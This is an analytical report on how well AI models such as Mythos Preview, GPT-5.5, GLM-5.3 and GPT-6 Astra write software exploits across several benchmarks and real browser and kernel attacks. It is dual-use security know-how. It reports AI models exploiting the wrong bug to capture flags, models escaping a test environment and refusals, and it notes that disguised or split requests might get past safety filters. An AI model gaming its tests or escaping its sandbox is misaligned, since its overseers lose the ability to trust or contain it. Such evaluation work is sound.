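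The two leading models did well on different targets. With defences on, Mythos Preview still exploited almost half of the V8 bugs it had exploited with them off, while GPT-5.5 still exploited only three of 27. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 still exploited eight of 22 and Mythos Preview three of 12. The kernel numbers are small, but GPT-5.5 was ahead both with defences off and with them on.

Wang and colleagues report that agents "still succeed on 37 userspace tasks, 20 V8 tasks, and 12 kernel tasks" with the defences on. These totals add up the successes of all the models, so a bug that two models exploited counts twice. The number of different bugs is between 50 and 69. It is at least 50 because Mythos Preview exploited 25 userspace bugs and 17 V8 bugs, and GPT-5.5 exploited eight kernel bugs.

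The models mostly got past the defences in ways human exploit writers already knew. They got around address randomisation by leaking an address or guessing the few parts of it they couldn't work out. They escaped V8's sandbox with published techniques. Heelan's agents had also relied on known gaps when they attacked QuickJS.

GPT-5.4's V8 exploit, described above, failed with the defences on. It could no longer locate things in memory once addresses were randomised, and the sandbox blocked the forged objects that the exploit used to take control.

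Some of the fall from 157 to 45 may be due to chance rather than the defences. The models had to exploit each bug a second time, and they would probably have failed on some of them even with the defences off. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the same bugs without defences, and ExploitGym reports no such comparison. In the kernel, restricting user namespaces may also have made some bugs unreachable, and so impossible for anyone to exploit.

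The figure of 45 may also underestimate what Mythos Preview could do against protected software, because the model never got to try the other 741 bugs with the defences on. It had failed on all of them with the defences off, so most were probably too hard or impossible, but a second attempt might have succeeded on a few.

With the V8 sandbox on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 17 of 185 V8 bugs (9%) in ExploitGym, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of bugs, since ExploitBench chose ones that were likely to allow code execution, while ExploitGym included many crashes from automated testing. ExploitBench also supplied the patch and counted the best of three runs. Neither percentage measures the share of all V8 bugs the model could exploit, and both tests left out Chrome's larger sandbox.

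### Six hours instead of two

Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the bugs, and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues retested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit to see the effect of more time. They left out the other models because of the cost.

Opus 4.6 made almost all of its progress in the first half hour. It had 15 successes after two hours and 16 after six. Mythos Preview went from 127 successes to 204 over the same four hours, and Wang and colleagues saw no clear sign that it was levelling off. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the research group's own newsletter, concludes that only the strongest agents can keep up this kind of multi-stage reasoning when they have more time.

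That conclusion is hard to check with only two models, but the difference between them is large. Opus 4.6 had plenty of time left but couldn't use it, whereas Mythos Preview could, so Mythos Preview's two-hour score is well below what it can do. The six-hour runs also help explain why the ability to write exploits can seem to appear suddenly. If a model can't build on its own partial progress, more time helps it very little, and a tester might reasonably conclude that the task is out of reach.

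Mythos Preview had 127 successes at the two-hour mark of the longer run, but 157 in the main experiment, which also lasted two hours. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Conditions may have differed between the two runs, for instance in how fast the model's responses arrived. A difference of 30 between two results for the same model is a reason not to make too much of the 37 successes that separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

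A time limit also makes scores depend on how fast a company can run its model. When OpenAI later tested its GPT-5.6 models, it used a faster connection than the one it sells to the public, then adjusted the reported times to match the public service. Some adjusted times exceeded the two- or six-hour limit, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). ExploitBench avoids this problem by limiting turns.

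### Models that gave up or refused

Opus 4.7 exploited seven bugs, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes per bug, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The researchers found from the records that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and stopped.

Stopping early on a bug that can't be exploited is the right decision and saves money, but Opus 4.7 clearly also gave up on bugs that other models exploited. In ExploitBench, it built primitives inside V8 on 12 of 41 bugs, so its low score on ExploitGym probably reflects a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues had noticed the problem and ran Opus 4.7 one step below its highest reasoning setting, whereas they ran Opus 4.6 at the maximum.

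GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The researchers used access programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic that removed the filters the companies place around their models, but not the models' trained tendency to refuse. The scores of models that refused may therefore understate what they could do. The effect is small for GPT-5.4, because 36 refusals are 4% of the tasks.

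Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters back on. The filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit. In 88.2% of cases, they stopped the agent before it took any action. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and was still looking around, with no progress towards an exploit, when the filters cut it off.

The same model exploited 120 bugs with the filters off and none with them on. However, the agents used the benchmark's standard prompt, which openly asks for an exploit. Someone determined to misuse the model would try to disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking parts, which the experiment didn't test. The filters also blocked a task with a legitimate use, since a security team would make much the same request to find out whether a bug is dangerous.

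## From published patches to exploits

ExploitGym gave its models a description of each bug and an input that triggered it. Attackers usually get less help, but they can often study the patch, because software makers have to publish a fix to distribute it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could write exploits from patches. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws. By October, an open-weight model had used patches to break into complete, current versions of Firefox.

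### What a patch gives away

Suppose the developers of the document viewer fix its title bug by adding a length check. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can tell from the added check which function was faulty and that a title longer than 64 bytes will trigger the flaw. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It also works on software whose source code is secret, because a tool called a decompiler can turn both compiled versions back into something like source code, although useful context such as variable names is missing.

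The patch doesn't show how to get a file past the viewer's earlier checks, what lies next to the buffer in memory, or how to get around address randomisation. An attacker who starts from a patch therefore has little left to discover about the vulnerability but must still write most of the exploit.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take people weeks, which gave users time to update. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. They also mention WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that began 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, but this is a poor measure of exploit-writing speed because WannaCry's creators reused a leaked exploit that the US National Security Agency had written before the patch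 came out. The other figures may also overstate how long the work took, since attackers don't necessarily start on the day a patch appears.

AI has meanwhile increased the number of patches to study. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic publication, reports that members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixing these flaws eventually makes software safer, but each published fix also gives attackers a clue to a flaw that they can exploit on systems where the fix hasn't been installed.

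### Eighteen Firefox patches

The 18 patches in Anthropic's test were for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla shipped them in February and March 2026. For each one, the model got the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and two compiled copies of the engine with a sanitizer, one from before the fix and one from after. ExploitBench had left in the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for each bug, but the researchers removed it and also withheld the security advisory and the original bug report. The model had a terminal and a text editor but no internet access. Like the original Firefox test, this one used a standalone JavaScript shell, so there was no browser sandbox to escape.

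Each of six models had three trials per patch, with a limit of three million tokens per trial. A PoC counted if it crashed the unpatched engine but not the patched one. A model that produced a PoC had three more trials to turn it into an exploit. The exploit had to read a random secret from a file that ordinary JavaScript can't reach, and had to fail on the patched engine.

The last requirement rules out most exploits that use an unrelated flaw, because they usually work on the new version too. ExploitGym needed AI judges to catch such exploits. The requirement can't catch all of them, because the new version also fixed other flaws. The researchers used an AI agent and manual inspection to remove duplicate exploits.

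Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 14 flaws and exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, the strongest of Anthropic's public models in the test, produced PoCs for 11 flaws but exploits for only two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one exploit each, and the other two models wrote none.

Exploit writing lagged in the older models too. The public models went from two PoCs, produced by Opus 4.5, to 11 in a few generations, while their exploits went from none to two. Xiao and colleagues call a PoC one of the hardest steps in creating an exploit, but in their results Opus 4.8 was much closer to Mythos Preview at producing PoCs than at turning them into exploits.

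Mythos Preview exploited twice as many distinct flaws here as in the original Firefox test, although it had to work on the flaw it was given. The two tests may share some flaws, because Firefox 148 also contained the fixes for the bugs that Opus 4.6 found.

Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes. It had 13 within 40 minutes, roughly half the time Opus 4.8 needed for 11, but the fourteenth took about three hours. The first exploit took just under an hour and the eighth about 12 hours, including the PoC. These times come from the fastest of three trials for each flaw and assume that all the trials run at once. An attacker who ran only one trial per flaw would probably have waited longer and got fewer exploits.

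The researchers measured reliability by running the three best models 50 times on each patch, this time asking only for a PoC. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. This consistency would help an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before users install the update, because failed runs waste time and money. The study has no equivalent figure for exploits.

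### Windows patches without the source code

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to work from the compiled files. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, later than the training data of every model they tested. Each flaw could let an attacker who was already running code on the machine from an ordinary account gain more privileges.

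The researchers gave the model the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public list of function names, a decompiled copy of the old version and a comparison showing which functions had changed. The model also got Microsoft's short advisory, which gives the type of flaw and its severity. The researchers did the decompiling and comparison in advance, which took about two hours for all the files, and left that out of the models' times. The model could test its code from an ordinary account on a running copy of Windows Server 2025. The researchers had set this copy to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, and a script reported how it had crashed.

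To check a PoC, the grader recompiled the model's code and ran it on a fresh virtual machine. The PoC had to crash Windows, while an exploit had to raise the ordinary account's privileges to SYSTEM, which has full control of the computer. An AI grader then read the records and reran the exploit to confirm that it used the assigned flaw and hadn't tampered with the check.

The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8 on both targets.

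| Target | Model | PoCs | Exploits | Exploits as a share of PoCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 patches | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Firefox, 18 patches | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Windows, 21 patches | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Windows, 21 patches | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows with 13 of the flaws, but neither wrote an exploit. In several trials, Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory and had leaked the addresses it needed, but it couldn't combine these primitives to take control. It got stuck much later in the process than most of the public models in ExploitBench.

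Mythos Preview's first Windows proof of concept took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours. The eight exploits cost about $2,000 each in usage fees.

The lack of source code for Windows didn't seem to hold Mythos Preview back much. It triggered 86% of the Windows flaws and exploited 38%, compared with 78% and 44% for Firefox. But the two sets aren't directly comparable. For Windows, the model had an advisory naming the type of flaw, which it didn't have for Firefox. Microsoft had also classified every Windows flaw as a way to gain privileges, so a larger share of them may have been exploitable.

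Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced PoCs that caused crashes for 13 of these, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which are based on human attackers, may need to change. The crashes are weak evidence for this, because Microsoft rates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, not how likely it is to cause a crash. Stronger evidence is that Mythos Preview gained full control through one of the flaws rated unlikely to be exploited.

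### How quickly updates reach users

For Firefox, which is open source, the patch gap is the time between Mozilla putting a fix in its public code and releasing the version that contains it. Users have no update to install during that time, which lasted a median of 19 days for the patches in Anthropic's study. Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before the release of Firefox 148.

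Microsoft releases the patch and the update for Windows together, usually on the second Tuesday of the month, so the gap depends on how long people take to install the update. Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, as an example of relatively fast patching. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview wrote the Windows exploits in hours. Industrial control systems and medical devices can stay exposed much longer, because their operators may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for the manufacturer.

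Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates between its major versions. This shortens the gap, but a week is still much longer than the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed for all eight Firefox exploits.

However, a working exploit for the JavaScript shell would not have got an attacker past the browser's sandbox. An attacker would also have to work out which of the many changes to Firefox's public code fix security flaws. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Anthropic's models did not have to pick out the fixes, and they also had Mozilla's severity ratings.

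### An open-weight model against the full browser

Epoch AI tested the whole attack in autumn 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the aim as imitating an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor would only have to open the page.

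GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each version took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Epoch had set a limit of 48 hours.

For each version, the model had the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. According to KIberblick, a person told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and it had no help after that. It identified the security fixes among the other code changes, decided which flaws to use and planned the attack.

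In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and built primitives that could read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's protections still stopped it from opening the file. The model spent the rest of the attempt adding stages to the attack, diagnosing browser crashes and dropping failed approaches, until the page could read the file.

The target was the complete browser with its sandbox on. According to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model used an unpublished flaw to escape from the isolated process that displays web pages. It rediscovered this flaw in each of the six cases. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

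The patches gave GLM-5.3 a way into the browser, but it had to discover the way out of the sandbox by itself, which makes the result a more impressive show of skill. However, all six successes depended on the same escape, so they are not fully independent. Now that Mozilla has fixed that flaw, an attacker would need to find another, which Epoch expects will make future attacks harder. The study doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 would find a new escape.

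GLM-5.3 carried out the attacks alone, but people with considerable expertise and money had done the preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in model usage fees on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic environment without internet access. An unsophisticated hacker couldn't have done all of that. But a real attacker wouldn't need to keep the model offline, as Epoch did to stop it from seeing information from after the release date.

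Reading files is also a lesser goal than full control of the computer, but it is still serious because the files can include saved passwords and the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. In April, Mythos Preview achieved the harder goal of gaining kernel access from a web page, but it needed human help and GLM-5.3 did not.

Attackers have time to write an exploit before the fix ships. Six versions came out in about 40 days, or about one a week, and an attacker can start on the day a version comes out because fixes for the next one are already public. Even an exploit that took the full 48 hours would be ready about five days before the next version. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes from test versions to the stable one more quickly, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could chain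 the flaws together.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders time to use the closed models first. This lag matters because anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

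The estimate depends on the kind of task. AISI ran GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, on 70 short tasks that included exploit writing, reverse engineering and cryptography. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has less confidence in the second comparison because it had fewer simulations. It also warned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

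Open-weight models were still well behind at writing exploits that month. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, then worked with the UK institute to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 bugs, while the strongest models averaged 20.

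The scores below give the share of ExploitBench capabilities that each model demonstrated across all the bugs. A model can earn a fairly high score without running its own code.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai's launch figures |
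| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai's launch figures |

The CAISI scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and turned on ExploitBench's automatic reminders for all the models. The launch figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

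GLM-5.3 came out in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and more than doubled its score. Z.ai's figures seem reasonable, although it had reason to present its own model favourably. It reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA, close to the 21.4% that CAISI measured and the 24% in the joint assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Both models use the same base model, so the improvement came from later training. Z.ai was concerned enough about these skills to hold back the parameters for two weeks while it worked on safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

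Anthropic took GLM-5.3 as a sign that other developers had caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. Blanco's article about Anthropic's warning, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 exploits for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, and the difference could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so by this measure the delay in catching up was at the short end of AISI's range.

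GLM-5.3 is further behind by other measures. eWeek reports that it exploited 130 ExploitGym bugs in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview exploited 204 in the same time in an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, though the conditions may have differed. Barry uses Epoch's combined index to estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

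Part of this disagreement probably comes from the old difference between triggering flaws and exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym but produced only about two thirds as many exploits on ExploitGym. According to KrASIA, Z.ai itself says GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation. The Firefox attacks show that it could still write a multi-stage exploit when given up to two days per target.

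Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in October that the warnings about GLM-5.3 were exaggerated. Blanco reports that Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and victims may be unable to tell which model, if any, wrote the exploit.

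## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: full marks on old bugs, less on new ones

By some measures GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview by the autumn of 2026, but the best closed models had improved further. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench. Astra scored 39.0% on a new version of the test, which OpenAI built from 20 more recent V8 bugs. OpenAI scored the two tests differently, so the gap is hard to interpret, but the new test is still the better guide to how much exploit writing had improved.

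### What "Critical" requires

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

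Particle News describes a model rated High, the level below Critical, as one that could enable working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. To be rated Critical, a model that can produce zero-day exploits must also work alone and succeed against many systems with strong defences. OpenAI must also apply safeguards earlier for a Critical model, while it is still developing it.

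OpenAI released its first model rated High in February 2026 and gave the same rating to the whole GPT-5.6 family in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating.

### Attacks on a browser and an operating system

The most direct evidence came from two long attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's security experts supervised the model but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies of a model that work on parts of a task.

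In the first attack, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days in a browser and combine them into an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the released version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit. After another 12 hours, the exploit worked against the official release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the victim only had to open an HTML file.

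In the second attack, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI's system card describes an exploit that used one of several new flaws, but its *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several.

Astra had almost no human help, unlike Mythos Preview when it produced its full chain in April. But OpenAI reports Astra's two attacks as separate exploits and doesn't say that Astra chained them together.

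OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own systems, such as programs that read particular file formats. Astra had to find a flaw in the source code and exploit it to recover a hidden flag. It succeeded on 10 targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, so exploits for those could not have been in either model's training data.

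### An outside test with a more cautious result

The security firm Irregular tested Astra and Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Some required the model to find a new flaw, and others supplied a known one. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty.

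| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for these models. The Elite result is weak evidence of a limit on their abilities because there were only seven Elite challenges.

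Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result. This may be because Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and 41 hours for the browser alone.

Irregular's results also raise the question of whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. In September, OpenAI's evidence was mainly exploits in one browser and one operating system. That is weak evidence for "many", but it is enough to justify stronger safeguards, since a model that can break into two such targets without help can probably break into others.

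### 100% on the old bugs

OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. A bug earned full marks if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution. Otherwise, its score was the share of the 16 capabilities that the model had shown in at least one attempt. A perfect score therefore means that Astra achieved code execution at least once on each of the 41 bugs. Sol scored 78.5%.

OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the results. In one task, Astra was supposed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, the flaw for which Mythos Preview had written an unusually reliable exploit. Astra failed, but then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to achieve code execution.

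This suggests that the 41 successes may rest on fewer than 41 bugs. ExploitBench uses old versions of V8, and a flaw fixed in 2024 may be present in many earlier versions. A model that has memorized one good exploit could therefore use it in several tasks. ExploitGym's AI judges would reject such an attempt, but ExploitBench's grader mainly checks what an exploit can do. Astra also got its perfect score at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Memorization would explain this, but a very capable model might do the same without it.

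### 39.0% on the new ones

For the rebuilt test, OpenAI chose 20 high-severity V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI, the bugs come from 13 stable Chrome releases. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

Memorisation is one possible reason why Astra did so much worse on the new bugs than on the old ones. The new bugs could not have been in its training data. It also could not easily exploit another published flaw instead, because the recent versions of V8 had already fixed most of the flaws it had seen in training. But the rebuilt test differs from the original in other ways that would also lower the score.

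Astra's score of 39.0% on 20 bugs seems to be an average over repeated attempts. OpenAI describes the results as rates of code execution, and the score can't be the share of bugs that Astra exploited at least once, because 39% of 20 is 7.8. All the published scores would fit 200 trials, with 78 successes for Astra.

An average can be a much stricter measure than the best of five attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each bug on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them ($1 - 0.61^5 \approx 0.92$), and the scoring rule would explain nearly all of the gap. If it always exploited the same 39% of the bugs and never the rest, it would score 39% under either rule. Astra is probably somewhere between these two cases, so the scoring rule probably explains part of the gap.

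The new bugs may also be harder. The original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, but OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may not. If eight of the 20 were impossible to exploit, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra's score would be about two thirds of that. The new test also includes official Chrome releases as targets, not just V8.

The new test had a limit of 300 turns. Sol scored 5.5%, but OpenAI reports that it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The limit probably affected Astra less, because Astra needed far fewer tokens.

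OpenAI's evidence doesn't separate these causes. Rescoring the old bugs by the average of all attempts would remove the effect of the scoring rule, though the new bugs might still be harder. Memorisation clearly helped with at least one of the old tasks, but the drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much of Astra's skill came from memory.

Comparing Astra with Sol on the new bugs is more useful, because both models faced the same bugs and the same kind of scoring. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol did, even using the higher of Sol's scores, 11.5%. On the old bugs, Sol scored 78.5%, so even a perfect score would be less than 1.3 times as high.

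### Two unknown flaws

While working on the new bugs, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. *Path to Astra* describes them as parts of one exploit chain, but the system card refers to chains in the plural, so Astra may not have used the two together. OpenAI reported both flaws to the software's maintainers.

Models in ExploitGym had also switched to other flaws, but some of those may have been public for years. Astra found two flaws that the maintainers didn't know about, as a step in writing exploits for old ones.

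Even so, Astra's advantage over Sol was much larger in turning V8 flaws into code execution than in finding and triggering flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI tested the latter with SEC-bench Pro, which uses 183 vulnerabilities from Chrome's and Firefox's engines. A model passes by writing a PoC for the right flaw and doesn't need to write an exploit. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%. The gap may be smaller partly because SEC-bench Pro left less room for improvement.

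### Why the ExploitGym scores do not form one series

On ExploitGym, OpenAI reported 42.4% for Astra in September and 48.5% for a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. In June, OpenAI had published a score of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That is a better baseline than the 13.4% in the original study, where GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of 898 bugs.

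OpenAI seems to have used all 898 of the original bugs, since 233 successes out of 898 would give the figure of 25.95%. GPT-5.5 apparently exploited 113 more of them than it had in the study, and a different set of bugs probably wasn't the reason.

A longer time limit is the most likely explanation. GPT-5.5 often ran out of time under the study's two-hour limit, and OpenAI has used a six-hour limit in other ExploitGym tests. In the study, four extra hours raised Mythos Preview's total by 61%. GPT-5.5's score rose by 94%, so extra time may not explain the whole increase, although GPT-5.5 also had more unfinished attempts that extra time could help.

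A looser rule for success could have had a similar effect. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the study, or 23.4% of the total, if we count those it reached through the wrong bug. OpenAI may also have used a better harness or more reasoning. Its September table gives each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort.

For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 bugs, which keeps the test environment offline and doesn't let models install packages. These restrictions were meant to prevent cheating and make it harder for models to escape from the test, as OpenAI's models had done in July. OpenAI also replaced the time limit with a token limit.

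| Published | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 898 bugs, two hours |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Probably 898 bugs and more time |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Same comparison as above |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 869 bugs, offline, no time limit |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Same comparison as above |
| November | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber's launch |
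| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Same comparison as above |

In the table, the scores of OpenAI's specialised models fall from 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June to 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber in November. Stricter test conditions are a more plausible explanation than a decline in ability, because some of the June successes may have depended on downloaded packages or on shortcuts that the offline version removes.

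Scores from the same announcement are safer to compare. Astra exploited 1.4 times as many bugs as Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 1.5 times as many as GPT-5.6 Cyber. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber exploited 1.5 times as many as the ordinary GPT-5.5, even though the two were less than four points apart on CyberGym, which only requires triggering a crash.

Comparisons with other companies' models need more care. OpenAI's September table lists 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 30.4% for Mythos 5.1. eWeek reported 247 bugs for Mythos 5 in six hours, which is 28.4% of 869, so OpenAI probably reused that result. Astra had no time limit, though OpenAI says removing the limit made little difference because its models are fast.

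A score of 100% isn't realistic either. The researchers roughly estimated that 60–70% of the bugs are exploitable. If that also holds for the updated version, and OpenAI left the main defences off, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 70–80% of the exploitable bugs. In that case, later models may gain little on this test even if they improve a lot.

### 948 Linux flaws

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for security work, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI rates it Critical, as it does Astra. At first, only a small group of approved customers could use it, because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Ordinary Astra refuses to write exploits, and OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the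 tests above.

The largest result was on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system in which some agents search the code for flaws, and later stages confirm each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. With GPT-6 Cyber, the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%), according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Each exploit gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. In the original ExploitGym study, no model had exploited more than 22 of 193 kernel bugs.

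In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview's 181 exploits came almost entirely from two flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 948 kernel exploits used 948 distinct flaws. OpenAI also counts vulnerabilities rather than attempts, and its system generated patches for all of them. The total could still shrink if the kernel's maintainers decide that some of the flaws share a cause and need only one fix, but it would have to shrink enormously to resemble the Firefox result.

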